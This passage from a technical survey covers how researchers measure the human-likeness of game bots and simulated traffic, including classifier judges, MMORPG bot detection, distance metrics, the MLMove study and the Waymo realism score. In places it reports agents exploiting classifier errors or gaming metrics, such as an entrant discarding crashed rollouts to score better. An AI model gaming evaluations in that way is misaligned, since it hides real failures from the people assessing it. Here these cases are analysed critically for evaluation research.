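Devlin and colleagues wanted a classifier that could stand in for the human judges in their navigation study. They had too few human verdicts to train one on, so they trained classifiers to tell people from agents and used the verdicts only to check the results. The human recordings came from four players for training and three others for testing.

They compared six neural networks with four kinds of input. Two networks received the character's position at each moment, and two received the video frames. In each pair, one network judged every moment separately and the other read the moments in order. A fifth network received a picture of the whole path drawn from above. The last received a "bar code" of the video, made by squashing each frame into a line of pixels and stacking the lines.

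Both position networks classified 85% of the test recordings correctly, while the network that saw the path from above classified only 58.3% correctly. If the test set was evenly balanced, and ignoring sampling error, the position networks' accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.70, and the other network's accuracy implies only 0.17 for the same behaviour.

The position networks did best, which is surprising because human judges see a video, not a list of coordinates. Devlin and colleagues think the video networks probably overfitted, learning details of the training videos that didn't carry over to new ones. Overfitting would be easy with only 100 human recordings for training and validation.

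The best networks agreed well with the human judges when one clip showed a person and the other an agent. But the agents were crude and easy to spot. In every such pair, most judges correctly picked the person, so any classifier that could identify people would have agreed with them, whether or not it used the same clues.

The networks did poorly on a harder test, predicting which of the two agents the judges would find more human-like. For all six, the correlations between their rankings of these clips and the judges' rankings were low, and some were negative. The training may partly explain this, because both agents were labelled "agent" and nothing in the data indicated that one was more human-like. Such poor performance is a serious weakness in a tool for developers, who would mainly want to know whether a new version of an agent is more human-like than the last one.

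Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding an agent for fooling one of these classifiers, because the agent could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of becoming more like a person. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest retraining the classifier whenever improved bots start to pass as people. This would help, but scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

### Where programs judge better than people

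Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran the largest comparison of human and program judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, with 72,191 Turing-like tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tasks involved language and vision, not games or driving. People and AI models captioned images, did word association, held conversations, named the main colour in a picture and listed the objects in it. In an eye-movement task, judges saw where a person or a model had looked in an image.

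Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, a simple, fairly old type of classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of points. Zhang and colleagues report how often each kind of judge recognised human answers and how often it recognised machine answers. The average of those two rates is the balanced accuracy, so the minimum-distance formula applies to it.

| Task | Human judges' accuracy | Minimum distance | Simple AI judges' accuracy | Minimum distance |
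|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 57% | 0.13 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Conversation | 57% | 0.13 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Naming objects | 58% | 0.16 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Eye movements | 57% | 0.13 | 80% | 0.59 |

The AI judges were much better at telling the models' answers from people's than the human judges, who did only a little better than guessing. The human verdicts alone would therefore make the models seem closer to passing than they were. In some tasks, the AI judges also had less information than the human judges. They judged captions without seeing the image, and single sentences where people read whole conversations.

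The models that were hardest to detect also differed between human judges and programs. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the support vector machine. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, judges took it for human 67% of the time, which was more often than they correctly identified people talking to each other as human. A model that has learned to sound friendly and natural may repeat the same few patterns, which a reader of one conversation wouldn't notice but a classifier trained on hundreds could detect.

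People were better than the AI judges at telling whether a person or a machine had named a colour. On the tasks where the AI judges did better, they had trained on far more labelled examples than people had. When Zhang and colleagues cut the captioning classifier's training to 40 examples and gave people feedback on a similar number, people did better than the classifier. The classifiers also did worse on models absent from their training. They still beat people on captions and word associations, but were slightly behind them on conversation. A developer who tests a new kind of agent with an old classifier should expect the same drop in performance.

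Human judges did much better when they could ask their own questions. In a live version of the conversation test, they distinguished GPT-3.5 from a person every time, though they made some mistakes with a later model whose safeguards were switched off. The classifiers in these studies could only use recordings. A program that could interact with an agent, for example by stepping in front of it to see how it reacts, might detect far more. Devlin and colleagues suggest this kind of interaction for detecting finer differences.

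The eye-movement task is probably the closest of the six to game play, because its classifier worked from a series of positions. People have little practice at judging where someone looked, and human judges were right only half the time when they saw eye movements overlaid on the wrong image. People have much more experience of watching characters walk and run, so the gap between human judges and classifiers might be smaller in a game.

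### Finding bots in online games

Companies that run large online role-playing games have a commercial reason to distinguish human players from bots. Thousands of players share one world, and some people use bots to collect valuable items all day, which they then sell for real money. The bots crowd out ordinary players and disrupt the game's economy.

The South Korean publisher NCSOFT looks for such bots in logs of where characters go. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe its system, BotTRep, in *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* and test it on the game *Lineage W*. The logs give each character's location once a minute. They don't show how smoothly the character turned or where the player was looking, so they lack most of the clues that human judges use.

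BotTRep divides the game's map into squares and represents a character's movements as a sequence of squares, which a neural network converts into a list of numbers. To train the network, the researchers split short stretches of movement in two. The network learns to give similar numbers to two parts of the same stretch and different numbers to parts of different stretches, so nobody has to label any bots. Because characters can teleport, the network learns which places players tend to visit in the same stretch instead of relying on distances on the map.

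A clustering algorithm then groups characters whose numbers are very close, with at least four to a group, and leaves everyone else ungrouped. Ordinary players mostly remain ungrouped because they spend their days so differently. The strictest setting picked out 928 of 26,136 records. Characters in the same group had often been in the same places within the same half hour, while characters from different groups almost never had. Login details, which the clustering did not use, suggested that nearly every group had a single owner.

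A newer version runs on ordinary processors and costs much less to train. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has used it since late 2024, and that it and a variant of BotTRep now cover seven games. At the strictest setting, 91% of the groups in one game and 85% in another met the company's own criteria for confirmation. A looser setting caught about three times as many characters, but the confirmed share fell to 84% and 80%. The criteria aren't a completely independent check, because they include how consistently a group's members behave, which is close to what the clustering detects.

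Bots can also resemble one another in how quickly they level up, because those that follow the same efficient route progress at almost the same pace. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, clustered characters by the number of minutes they took to reach each level, up to level 50. A language model then checked each group and removed characters that didn't seem to belong. In one game, this cut the number of suspects from about 92 a day to 50, and the average number of apparent owners per group from 2.7 to 1.8. Some of the drop in owners is automatic, because a smaller group can include fewer owners.

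#### Copies that look human one at a time

All three systems detect characters that are too similar to one another, rather than characters that are unlike people. Suppose a game company fills a quiet server with 50 copies of an agent, and they all replay the same recording of one randomly chosen person's evening of play. Each copy would pass any test of single recordings, because its recording shows a real person playing. But anyone who compared two copies would see that they played identically. The distance between agents and people is therefore zero when measured on single recordings, but close to 1 when measured on groups of 50.

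Copies of a cloned policy would vary more than this, because the policy picks its actions at random according to its probabilities. They could still be alike in a way that people are not. If half of all players always turn left at a fork in the road and the other half always turn right, a cloned policy with no memory of its earlier turns would go left half the time. Its first turn would look like a person's, but after ten visits every person would have gone the same way each time, while only about one copy in 500 would have.

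Longer records also make small differences easier to detect. If people turn left 50% of the time and an agent does so 60% of the time, the best possible classifier is right 55% of the time after one turn, about 84% after 100 independent turns and about 98% after 400. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves the general result for text, that the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples from each source grows. An agent may therefore pass as human in a ten-second clip but be easy to detect after a week of play on the same server.

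#### Why people still review the results

In all of these systems, a person decides whether to ban anyone. Kim and colleagues explained in 2025 that banning an innocent player can lead to a lawsuit, and that the company must be able to explain why it thought an account was a bot. The 2026 paper describes the system as "mining" for suspects rather than detecting bots, because it only gives reviewers groups to examine.

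Even a very accurate detector would need this review if bots were rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 95 of the 100 bots and 99 of the 9,900 people, so just over half of the flagged accounts will belong to people. The same detector would be right 97% of the time in a test with equal numbers of people and bots, which could make review seem unnecessary. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of flagged people to about ten.

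Reviewers also know things about a game that aren't in the movement records. One of the games in the 2026 paper has a built-in mode that keeps a character hunting near one spot, so several ordinary players can stay in the same place for hours without breaking any rule. Reviewers compare login times, detailed movements and trades before they decide. Bot operators adapt to detection, so the company keeps its criteria secret.

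These detectors are mostly used against scripted bots. Kim and colleagues define bots as programs that carry out pre-defined behaviour systematically and repeatedly, and the clustering depends on that repetition. Success against such programs is therefore weak evidence that the detectors would catch imitation-pretrained agents. The clustering might catch a group of cloned agents that all went to the same places at the same times, but it would probably leave a single one ungrouped, like ordinary players. It would probably also miss an agent that spent all day walking in a pattern no person would choose, as long as no other characters did the same.

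## Comparing game statistics with human play

A classifier can detect that an agent plays differently from people without showing what a developer should fix. Behavioural statistics (measured quantities such as speed, position or shots fired) are more useful for this because they can reveal, for example, that an agent stands in the open too much or dies too soon.

The researcher first chooses game statistics and measures them in recordings of human play. The agent then plays from the same starting conditions, because otherwise a difference in play might only reflect a harder map or a smaller team. The Waymo challenge for simulated traffic also starts from recorded scenes. Finally, the researcher compares the human and agent distributions of each statistic, not just the averages, because two groups can have the same average and still play very differently.

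### Two ways to measure the difference

The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, like reshaping piles of earth. Each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

Suppose people throw one grenade in 50% of rounds, two in 30% and three in 20%, while an agent throws one in 20%, two in 30% and three in 50%. The most efficient way to turn the agent's distribution into the human one is to move 0.3 of the probability from three grenades to one. Each unit of probability moves by two grenades, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 grenades.

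For a single quantity, there is a shortcut that uses the cumulative distributions U and V, which give the share of cases at or below each value:

W = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx.

In the example, people throw at most one grenade in 50% of rounds and the agent does so in 20%, a gap of 0.3. They throw at most two in 80% and 50% of rounds respectively, which is also a gap of 0.3. The earth mover's distance is the sum of these gaps, 0.6, while the total variation distance is 0.3. If the agent threw ten grenades instead of three in the 30% of rounds that make up its excess of threes, the earth mover's distance would rise to 2.7 and the total variation distance would stay at 0.3.

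Dynamic time warping compares two individual runs. It pairs the moments of one run with the moments of the other, keeping both in order, but it can pair one moment with several. The result is the smallest possible total difference between paired moments. If D(i, j) is that total for the first i moments of run x and the first j moments of run y, then

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)).

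Suppose a person walks along a corridor through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. One agent waits a moment before setting off, so its positions are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Dynamic time warping pairs both of its zeros with the person's zero and gives a distance of 0. The earth mover's distance between the positions is 0.3, because the agent spends more of its time at the start. Another agent walks the corridor in the opposite direction, through 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its positions have the same distribution as the person's, so the earth mover's distance is 0, but dynamic time warping gives 8.

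The earth mover's distance doesn't capture the order of events when it compares pooled positions. Dynamic time warping can miss pauses, so it isn't enough on its own to test whether an agent hesitates like a person.

### How far apart are two groups of people?

Two samples of human play differ from each other, so the distance between an agent's play and human play means little without a human baseline. Resampling is an easy way to get one. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks for AI models, draws a random sample from the human answers, with repeats allowed, and measures its distance from the original answers. The average distance over 1,000 draws estimates how much difference chance alone would produce.

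*COGENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, accounts for how much people differ from one another, which resampling doesn't measure. It divides the average distance between an agent and a person by the average distance between two people doing the same task. A ratio of 1 means the agent differs from a person about as much as another person would.

But a low ratio can be misleading. Suppose players' typical speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two players picked at random differ by 0.33 on average, but an agent that always moves at 0.5 differs from a random player by only 0.25 on average. Its ratio is 0.75, so it seems closer to people than they are to one another, even though it has none of their variety.

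*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) describes a similar problem in economic games. One Turing-style score rewards a model when its answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. If a model always gives the most common human answer, its answer is never less typical than the person's, which helps explain why some models seem more human-like than humans. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem. In the speed example, the earth mover's distance is 0.25 for the agent with one speed and 0 for an agent whose speeds vary just as people's do.

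When an agent is meant to imitate one person, comparing it with other people as controls helps show whether it has learned that person's style or just the way most people play. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) tested agents trained to copy individual players of a strategy game. The agents moved much like the players they copied, and most had a similar death rate, but they generally had little in common with the control players. The match was weaker for attacking play.

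### Bots trained on professional *Counter-Strike*

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie et al., 2024) compared game statistics on a much larger scale than earlier studies of shooter bots. Its bot, MLMove, plays a practice mode of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* in which a planted bomb will explode in 40 seconds. Up to three defenders protect the bomb while up to four attackers try to defuse it.

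MLMove learned from 123 hours of professional play on a single map. Every 125 milliseconds, a neural network picks a movement command for each player from 97 options, which combine direction, speed and jumping. Hand-written rules do the aiming and shooting, so only the movement is cloned. The researchers compared MLMove with the bot that comes with the game and with a scripted bot that a skilled player had developed over several months. The scripted bot used the same aiming and shooting rules as MLMove.

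The data held back from training included 1,430 suitable rounds. Each kind of bot played all of these rounds five times, controlling every player on both teams. The table gives the median earth mover's distance from human play over the five repetitions. Each row has its own units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Statistic | MLMove | Scripted bots | Game's own bots |
|---|---|---|---|
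| Map positions | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Kill locations | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Lifetimes | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

MLMove was closer to the professionals than the scripted bots were on every statistic. It stayed near walls when attacking and near cover when defending, while the other bots often crossed open ground. The scripted bots needed fewer shots per kill than people did because they stopped moving whenever they saw an enemy, which makes shots more accurate but the shooter easier to hit.

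The table doesn't include a baseline distance between two samples of professional play. A distance of 8.2 for map positions is clearly better than 14.7, but it could still be several times that baseline.

#### Mistakes and teamwork

Durst and colleagues also looked for two common mistakes by defenders that an expert would recognise: leaving high ground and giving up an established defensive position. MLMove made at least one of these mistakes in about as many rounds as the professionals did, and in far fewer rounds than the other bots.

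To measure teamwork, the MLMove paper defined five ways for two attackers to approach from different directions and six ways for three defenders to spread out. It counted the rounds in which each arrangement occurred and calculated how far each bot's count was from the human count. For the attacking arrangements, the median error was 27% for MLMove, 55% for the scripted bots and 58% for the game's own bots. For the defensive arrangements, the median errors were 13%, 42% and 87%, respectively.

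These counts add information about whether two teammates were in the right places at the same time. The map statistic can't show this because it pools all the moments that players spend in each place.

#### What the evaluators thought

Fifteen people, ranging from novices to players of the highest rank, evaluated eight rounds. For each round, they watched four unlabelled videos, one of the professionals and one of each kind of bot, and ranked them by how well the movement matched their "expectation of how humans would move in that situation". An overhead camera showed players through walls, so the evaluators could follow whole teams.

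Durst and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to combine the 120 rankings. The professionals came first, followed by MLMove, the scripted bots and the game's own bots. MLMove's rating was 16% to 59% higher than the other bots', but these percentages are hard to interpret because TrueSkill ratings have no natural zero. The order is more reliable, with p below 0.00001 for every pair, though the test treats rankings from the same evaluator as independent. All the evaluators also saw the same eight rounds, so we can't be sure how well the order holds across the other 1,422.

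Experts also played with and against the bots. They found the game's built-in bots the least human-like, but they were too absorbed in playing to judge the others.

### Where the statistics and the evaluators disagreed

The game's own bots had lifetimes much closer to the professionals' than MLMove did, with a distance of 1.1 against 4.9, but the evaluators ranked the game's bots as the least human. A developer who measured only lifetimes would therefore have picked a less human-like bot.

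How long a player lives depends on where they stand and how well they and their opponents shoot. Errors in these can cancel out. A bot that wanders into the open should die early, but if its opponents are copies of itself and shoot badly, it may last about as long as a professional. This is only a possible explanation, since the researchers don't know how the game's own bots work.

MLMove had a different problem: too many of its players survived the full 40 seconds. Durst and colleagues attribute this to a cautious strategy that appears in the training data but not in the test rounds. The training data came from full matches, where a player who survives a lost round can keep their equipment for the next one, so hiding can make sense. MLMove may have imitated its training data quite faithfully and still scored badly because the people in the test rounds played differently.

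Durst and colleagues argue that their statistics correlate with the evaluators' judgements, but this is hard to establish with only three kinds of bot. The bots' order on map positions and kill locations matched the evaluators' ranking, but their order on lifetimes and shots per kill did not. Three kinds of bot can be ordered in only six ways, so a statistic unrelated to human-likeness would still have a one-in-six chance of matching.

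#### Jittering and checking twice

Expert evaluators noticed faults in MLMove that none of the four distances identifies. Its players sometimes jittered back and forth, or went back to check areas they had already cleared. They were also too aggressive in some team attacks and too passive in others.

The map statistic ignores the order in which a player visits places, so it is poor at detecting jittering and rechecking. A player who shuffles back and forth spends time in almost the same places as one who stands still, and rechecking adds time in places that people visit anyway.

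The design of MLMove probably contributes to the faults that the experts saw. The network receives only the current state of the game, so it has no record of which way a player was just moving or which corners the player has checked. Durst and colleagues left out the past because networks that see it tend to repeat their last action. Adding it moved most of the statistics further from human play. The distance for map positions rose from 8.2 to 11.8 and the distance for lifetimes from 4.9 to 7.7, although the distance for shots per kill fell from 2.1 to 1.2.

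### When each statistic matches but the combination is wrong

An agent can match people on every separate statistic and still combine the quantities very differently. In a shooter where an enemy is in view 20% of the time, people might fire whenever they see one and never otherwise. An agent that sees enemies and fires as often as people do, but fires only when no enemy is in view, would match both rates.

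| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy in view, firing | 20% | 0% |
| Enemy in view, not firing | 0% | 20% |
| No enemy in view, firing | 0% | 20% |
| No enemy in view, not firing | 80% | 60% |

The agent and the human players each fire 20% of the time and have an enemy in view 20% of the time, so the earth mover's distance between them is zero for each quantity on its own. But the agent holds fire in front of an enemy and then shoots at an empty room, which no human player in this game ever does. The earth mover's distance between the joint distributions, which cover both quantities together, is 0.4 if changing either quantity counts as one step.

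Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a finding that bots in *Unreal Tournament 2004* often pick up items without looking at them. Such a bot might collect the usual number of items and look in each direction about as often as people do, so the difference would show only if both behaviors were measured together.

Treating variables separately can also cause errors in an agent's actions. For example, a shooter bot might choose its horizontal and vertical aim independently. If one enemy is high on the left and another is low on the right, the bot can combine the height of one with the horizontal position of the other and aim at neither.

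Comparing all the quantities jointly could solve this problem, but the amount of data needed grows too quickly as quantities are added. Ten quantities with ten levels each have ten billion possible combinations, most of which will never appear in the recordings. Researchers can instead pick a few combinations in advance, as Durst and colleagues did for teamwork, but they will only find the problems they thought to look for. A classifier that works from the raw recordings might detect other problems, though it wouldn't necessarily show what they were.

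#### Order and context

Researchers can compare sequences instead of single moments to capture the order of events. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) cloned one highly skilled *Counter-Strike* player and measured the earth mover's distance between sequences of actions of several lengths. An agent that shakes its aim left and right might use each mouse movement about as often as the player did, but its longer sequences would differ from the player's. *MIMIC-D* (2025), a study of robots that learn to coordinate, treats each whole path as one item. It compares the shapes of pairs of paths using the Fréchet distance, then uses those distances to compute the earth mover's distance between the two collections of paths.

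The same action can be sensible in one situation and absurd in another, so accounting for context requires a different comparison. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* sorts situations into types, compares the actions that two players take within each type, and averages the results. This method would detect the agent that fires only at empty rooms, as long as the types separate rooms with enemies from rooms without. Chess researchers use an even stricter comparison, counting how often a program picks the same move as a person in the same position.

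The playstyle measure compares players only in types of situation that both encountered. If an agent spends half its time on a roof where no person ever goes, the measure leaves out that half. Comparing map positions would make the problem obvious, so using both kinds of statistic is better than using either alone.

### Do better statistics mean better verdicts?

The simulated-hand study by Guo and colleagues also includes both statistics and human verdicts, and it allows a comparison across seven agents. They measured both dynamic time warping and earth mover's distance, and converted each result to a score:

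1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance).

All distances are measured from recorded human runs. An agent scores 1 if it is as close to those runs as human runs are to one another, and 0 if it is only as close as an agent that moves at random. A negative score means the agent is further away than the random agent.

The three agents that used macro actions, the short blocks of movement learned from people, had higher average scores than the four that didn't. They also fooled judges more often, so the statistics and the verdicts matched on the largest difference, but they didn't match within each group. In both groups, the agent trained with an algorithm called IQL had the best average scores but fooled judges least often, at 32% with macro actions and 13% without. With only about 76 verdicts per agent, some of these differences could be chance, but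 there is no sign that the scores could replace the judges.

In the hammer task, the IQL agent with macro actions scored 0.92 for the similarity of its actions to a person's under dynamic time warping, close to the human level of 1, but its success rate at driving in the nail was 0%. A hand can follow a nearly human path and still miss the hammer by a centimetre, which barely changes the average distance but can make the attempt fail.

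Agents can also match human statistics without imitating human play. *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2026) trained agents for a two-against-two game using reinforcement learning and no human recordings. Each agent received six target numbers for qualities such as aggressiveness, mobility and cooperativeness, and earned a reward for bringing its statistics closer to them. The agents matched the score-based targets best and were less accurate on cooperation and mobility.

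A game company could set the agent's six targets from a real player's record and have the agent fill in when that player disconnects. The agent would match the player on those six numbers, at least roughly, because its training rewarded it for matching them. To find out whether it resembled the player in other ways, the company would have to measure something the training left out.

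## Scoring driving agents against recorded traffic

Companies test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, but these tests are of little use unless the other road users behave like real ones. The two simplest ways to control those road users are to replay recorded traffic and to have them follow rules. Replayed drivers repeat their recorded movements whatever the car under test does, so they seem more aggressive than real people, who would usually brake to avoid a crash. Rule-based drivers often follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) consider rule-based drivers too accommodating. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, add that such rules capture overall traffic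 patterns but don't reproduce the variety of individual drivers well.

Waymo, a self-driving car company, set up its challenge in 2023 to encourage more realistic simulated traffic. Each entry gets a realism meta-score between 0 and 1. The *Counter-Strike* study of MLMove pooled positions and lifetimes over many rounds before comparing them, but the Waymo score compares simulated and recorded movement one scene at a time. Driving too fast on a quiet street therefore can't be offset by driving too slowly on a motorway.

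### From one second of traffic to a score

Every scene comes from a recording by a Waymo car. The simulator receives a map, the traffic lights and the last 1.1 seconds of movement of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian the car detected nearby, up to 128 in total. It must then continue the scene for eight seconds in 0.1-second steps, accounting at each step for where everyone has moved. Waymo does not release the real continuations of the test scenes.

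A scene can unfold in many ways from the same opening second. For example, a driver who sees a yellow light may stop or carry on. Entrants therefore submit 32 rollouts of each scene. Scoring them takes five steps.

1. Measure a quantity, such as speed, throughout all 32 rollouts for each road user that counts towards the score. These are mostly the ones with a long enough recording to compare against.
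2. Sort the values into bins to make a histogram, and add 0.1 to the count in every bin so that none is empty.
3. Look up the probability that the histogram gives to what the recorded road user did at each moment.
4. Average these probabilities on a logarithmic scale to get a component score.
5. Add up the component scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and average the totals over all scenes.

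If qₜ is the probability from step 3 at moment t, and the recording has T usable moments, the component score is

m = exp[(1/T) × Σ ln qₜ].

With N scenes, and a weight wⱼ for component j, the realism meta-score is

M = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ mᵢⱼ.

Suppose the quantity is one car's speed. The 32 rollouts have 80 steps each, which makes 2,560 speeds. For simplicity, suppose the histogram has only four bins, with 640 speeds below 5 metres per second, 1,280 between 5 and 10, 640 between 10 and 15, and none higher. The bins' probabilities are then about 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.00004. If the recorded driver spent 40 steps in the lowest bin and 40 in the next, the component score is √(0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.35.

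Now suppose the driver went faster than 15 metres per second for one of the 40 slow steps. The score would fall to 0.32. Without the extra 0.1 in each bin, that one step, a tenth of a second long, would have reduced the score to zero.

Even a perfect copy of the recorded drive doesn't score 1, because the histogram pools all the moments of the eight seconds. A simulator that repeated the drive 32 times would put half the speeds in each of the two lowest bins and score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the most any histogram can score for this driver. The designers chose pooling so that a simulated driver could brake a little earlier or later than the real one without losing points, but it also discards much of the order of events. Montali and colleagues submitted copies of the recordings as an entry, which scored 0.722 overall, and they treat this score as the practical upper limit under the 2023 rules.

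Collisions are simpler to score, because a road user either collides at some point in the eight seconds or doesn't. If the recorded car had no collision and its simulated version crashes in two of the 32 rollouts, the component score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

#### The components and their weights

The 2023 score had nine components in three groups. Collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other component, to promote safety. The published results fit weights of 0.18 for each of those two and 0.09 for each of the other seven. The 2024 and 2025 results fit a different division of weight among the groups.

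| Group | Quantities in 2023 | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, change in turning speed | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Interactive | Distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Map-based | Distance to the road edge, leaving the road | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Time to collision is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one it is following if both kept their present speeds.

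Varying the simulated futures raises the score. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a motion-prediction model, which scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it sampled different futures. This makes sense if the aim is to match everything that people might do, because a simulator that always picks the likeliest future gives almost no probability to anything else a driver might have done.

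### Scores from different years

*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) compares models' scores on the 2025 test. CAT-K scored highest in that comparison, at 0.7846. It is a further-trained version of SMART, an imitation-pretrained model that picks each road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model picks the next word. The extra training uses CAT-K's own rollouts and keeps them close to the recordings. SMART scored 0.7814, and three other models scored in between, including the paper's own RosettaSim at 0.7833.

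These differences are tiny, and the group scores show where they could come from. CAT-K scored 0.493 on the kinematic group, 0.811 on the interactive and 0.918 on the map-based. Even the copied recordings scored only 0.33 for acceleration and 0.56 for speed in 2023, so the low kinematic score may not be a weakness.

Scores from different years are not comparable because Waymo has changed the metric several times. In December 2023 it corrected the calculations for collisions and leaving the road, which raised most scores. Waymo then changed the weights, and the 2025 version also counts traffic-light violations in the map-based group.

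The 2023 winner, MVTE, scored 0.645 under the corrected 2023 rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) gives its score on the 2024 leaderboard as 0.7302. The driving had hardly changed, if at all. In both years, the closest of MVTE's 32 rollouts was about 1.7 metres from the recorded path on average. CAT-K's 0.7846 and the 0.722 for copied recordings also come from different scoring systems, so comparing them doesn't show that simulated traffic has become more realistic than real traffic.

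### How a high score can hide bad driving

Liang mainly studies SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves vehicles by hand-written rules for following, changing lanes and crossing junctions. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters and scored 0.653 on the 2024 test, against 0.7511 for the best learned model. An agent can therefore get 87% of the best score without training on human driving. The rules were not enough on their own, because SUMO would have made every parked car drive away as soon as the simulation began.

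Eight seconds is also too short for many problems to appear. Liang ran three simulators for 60 seconds, and they ranked differently than on the leaderboard. TrafficBots, a learned model, had scored 0.699 for realism on the leaderboard, ahead of SUMO's 0.653. Over 60 seconds, its collision rate was 25% and its off-road rate was 15%, compared with 0.5% and 0.7% for SUMO. SMART collided slightly less often than SUMO but left the road more often, at 2.1%. In one SMART rollout, traffic waited sensibly at a large junction for most of a minute. Then the cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collided.

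Some entrants in 2023 scored well even though their simulated drivers didn't react to traffic as the rules required. Wayformer's score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice, probably because its small errors compounded. A similar model, MTR+++, planned two seconds at a time and scored 0.608, not far behind the winner. But a simulated driver that commits to two seconds of movement can't brake during that time if the car under test suddenly stops.

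The collision component can also favour traffic that is safer than real traffic. Recorded collisions are very rare, so a simulator nearly always scores higher if it removes its own. One entrant, CAD, discarded any simulated future that contained a crash and sampled another. Montali and colleagues point out that real roads have distracted drivers, and that a bad self-driving system should sometimes crash in simulation. If the simulator discards crashes, it may discard those that the self-driving car caused, making the car look safer than it is.

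#### Thinner traffic

In the official eight-second test, everyone simulates the same road users, and no new ones enter. Longer simulations need new vehicles to enter, or the roads gradually empty. Emptier roads make collisions less likely, which affects the scores.

Xiao and colleagues ran several simulators for 31 seconds. SMART and CAT-K, which never added vehicles, scored 0.828 and 0.826 on interaction. Their own simulator, RosettaSim, and the earlier InfGen both added vehicles and scored 0.766 and 0.745. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher scores to lighter traffic. This is plausible, but they are explaining why their own simulator did worse, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with the number of vehicles held constant.

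These figures come from a measure that Xiao and colleagues designed for long runs, where a simulated vehicle may have no recorded counterpart. It compares each stretch of simulation with the most similar recorded scenes. Earlier long-run measures compared each stretch with all the recordings, which could penalise a realistic motorway scene because most recorded traffic is slow. On eight-second runs, the new measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the official score, compared with 0.74 for the older approach.

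#### Counting scenes where something goes wrong

Someone watching a simulation would notice one car driving through another, even if the remaining 30 behaved perfectly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, therefore report the share of scenes with at least one abnormal event, such as a collision:

share = scenes with at least one event / all scenes.

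The share of scenes with a failure can be large even when each road user rarely fails. If 30 cars each have an independent 1% chance of colliding, about 26% of scenes will contain a collision.

On a random 2% of Waymo's validation scenes, 15.7% of CAT-K's simulated scenes had a collision, compared with 5.2% of the recorded ones. Most of the recorded "collisions" are probably small errors in the estimated positions of vehicles, since there surely wasn't a real crash in one scene out of 20. CAT-K's collision rate is still three times as high, although its realism meta-score on these scenes was 0.7647.

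Wang and colleagues attribute some of the bad driving to objects the recording car couldn't see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the recording car, the recording contains the braking but not the obstacle, and a model that imitates it may learn to stop for no reason. They added a second network that uses the whole simulated scene to make CAT-K less likely to produce movements that lead to crashes, pointless stops or traffic violations. The share of scenes with collisions fell to 10.8%, but the realism meta-score also fell, to 0.7189.

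In one scene, the recorded car slowed down and then disappeared from view after four seconds. CAT-K's version also slowed down, then stopped in the middle of an empty road, while the corrected version kept going. CAT-K scored 0.612 on this scene and the corrected version scored 0.510.

Wang and colleagues argue that the lower score reflects a trade-off between matching recordings and driving sensibly. Some of the lost realism is probably also lost variety, which a simulator of human drivers should have. After the correction, the average distance of CAT-K's 32 rollouts from the recorded path fell from 3.9 to 3.5 metres, but the distance of the closest rollout rose from 2.0 to 3.3 metres, so the rollouts must have become much more alike. The second network also learned from labels for the same kinds of event that the supplementary measure counts, so an improvement on that measure is unsurprising.

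### Self-play with a pinch of human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared realism with collisions more directly. They asked how much human driving data an agent needs if it learns mostly through self-play, where copies of the agent share the road. Self-play takes few resources, but it can produce habits that work only among the copies. Cars rewarded only for reaching a destination safely might learn to drive on the wrong side of the road, since every other car does the same.

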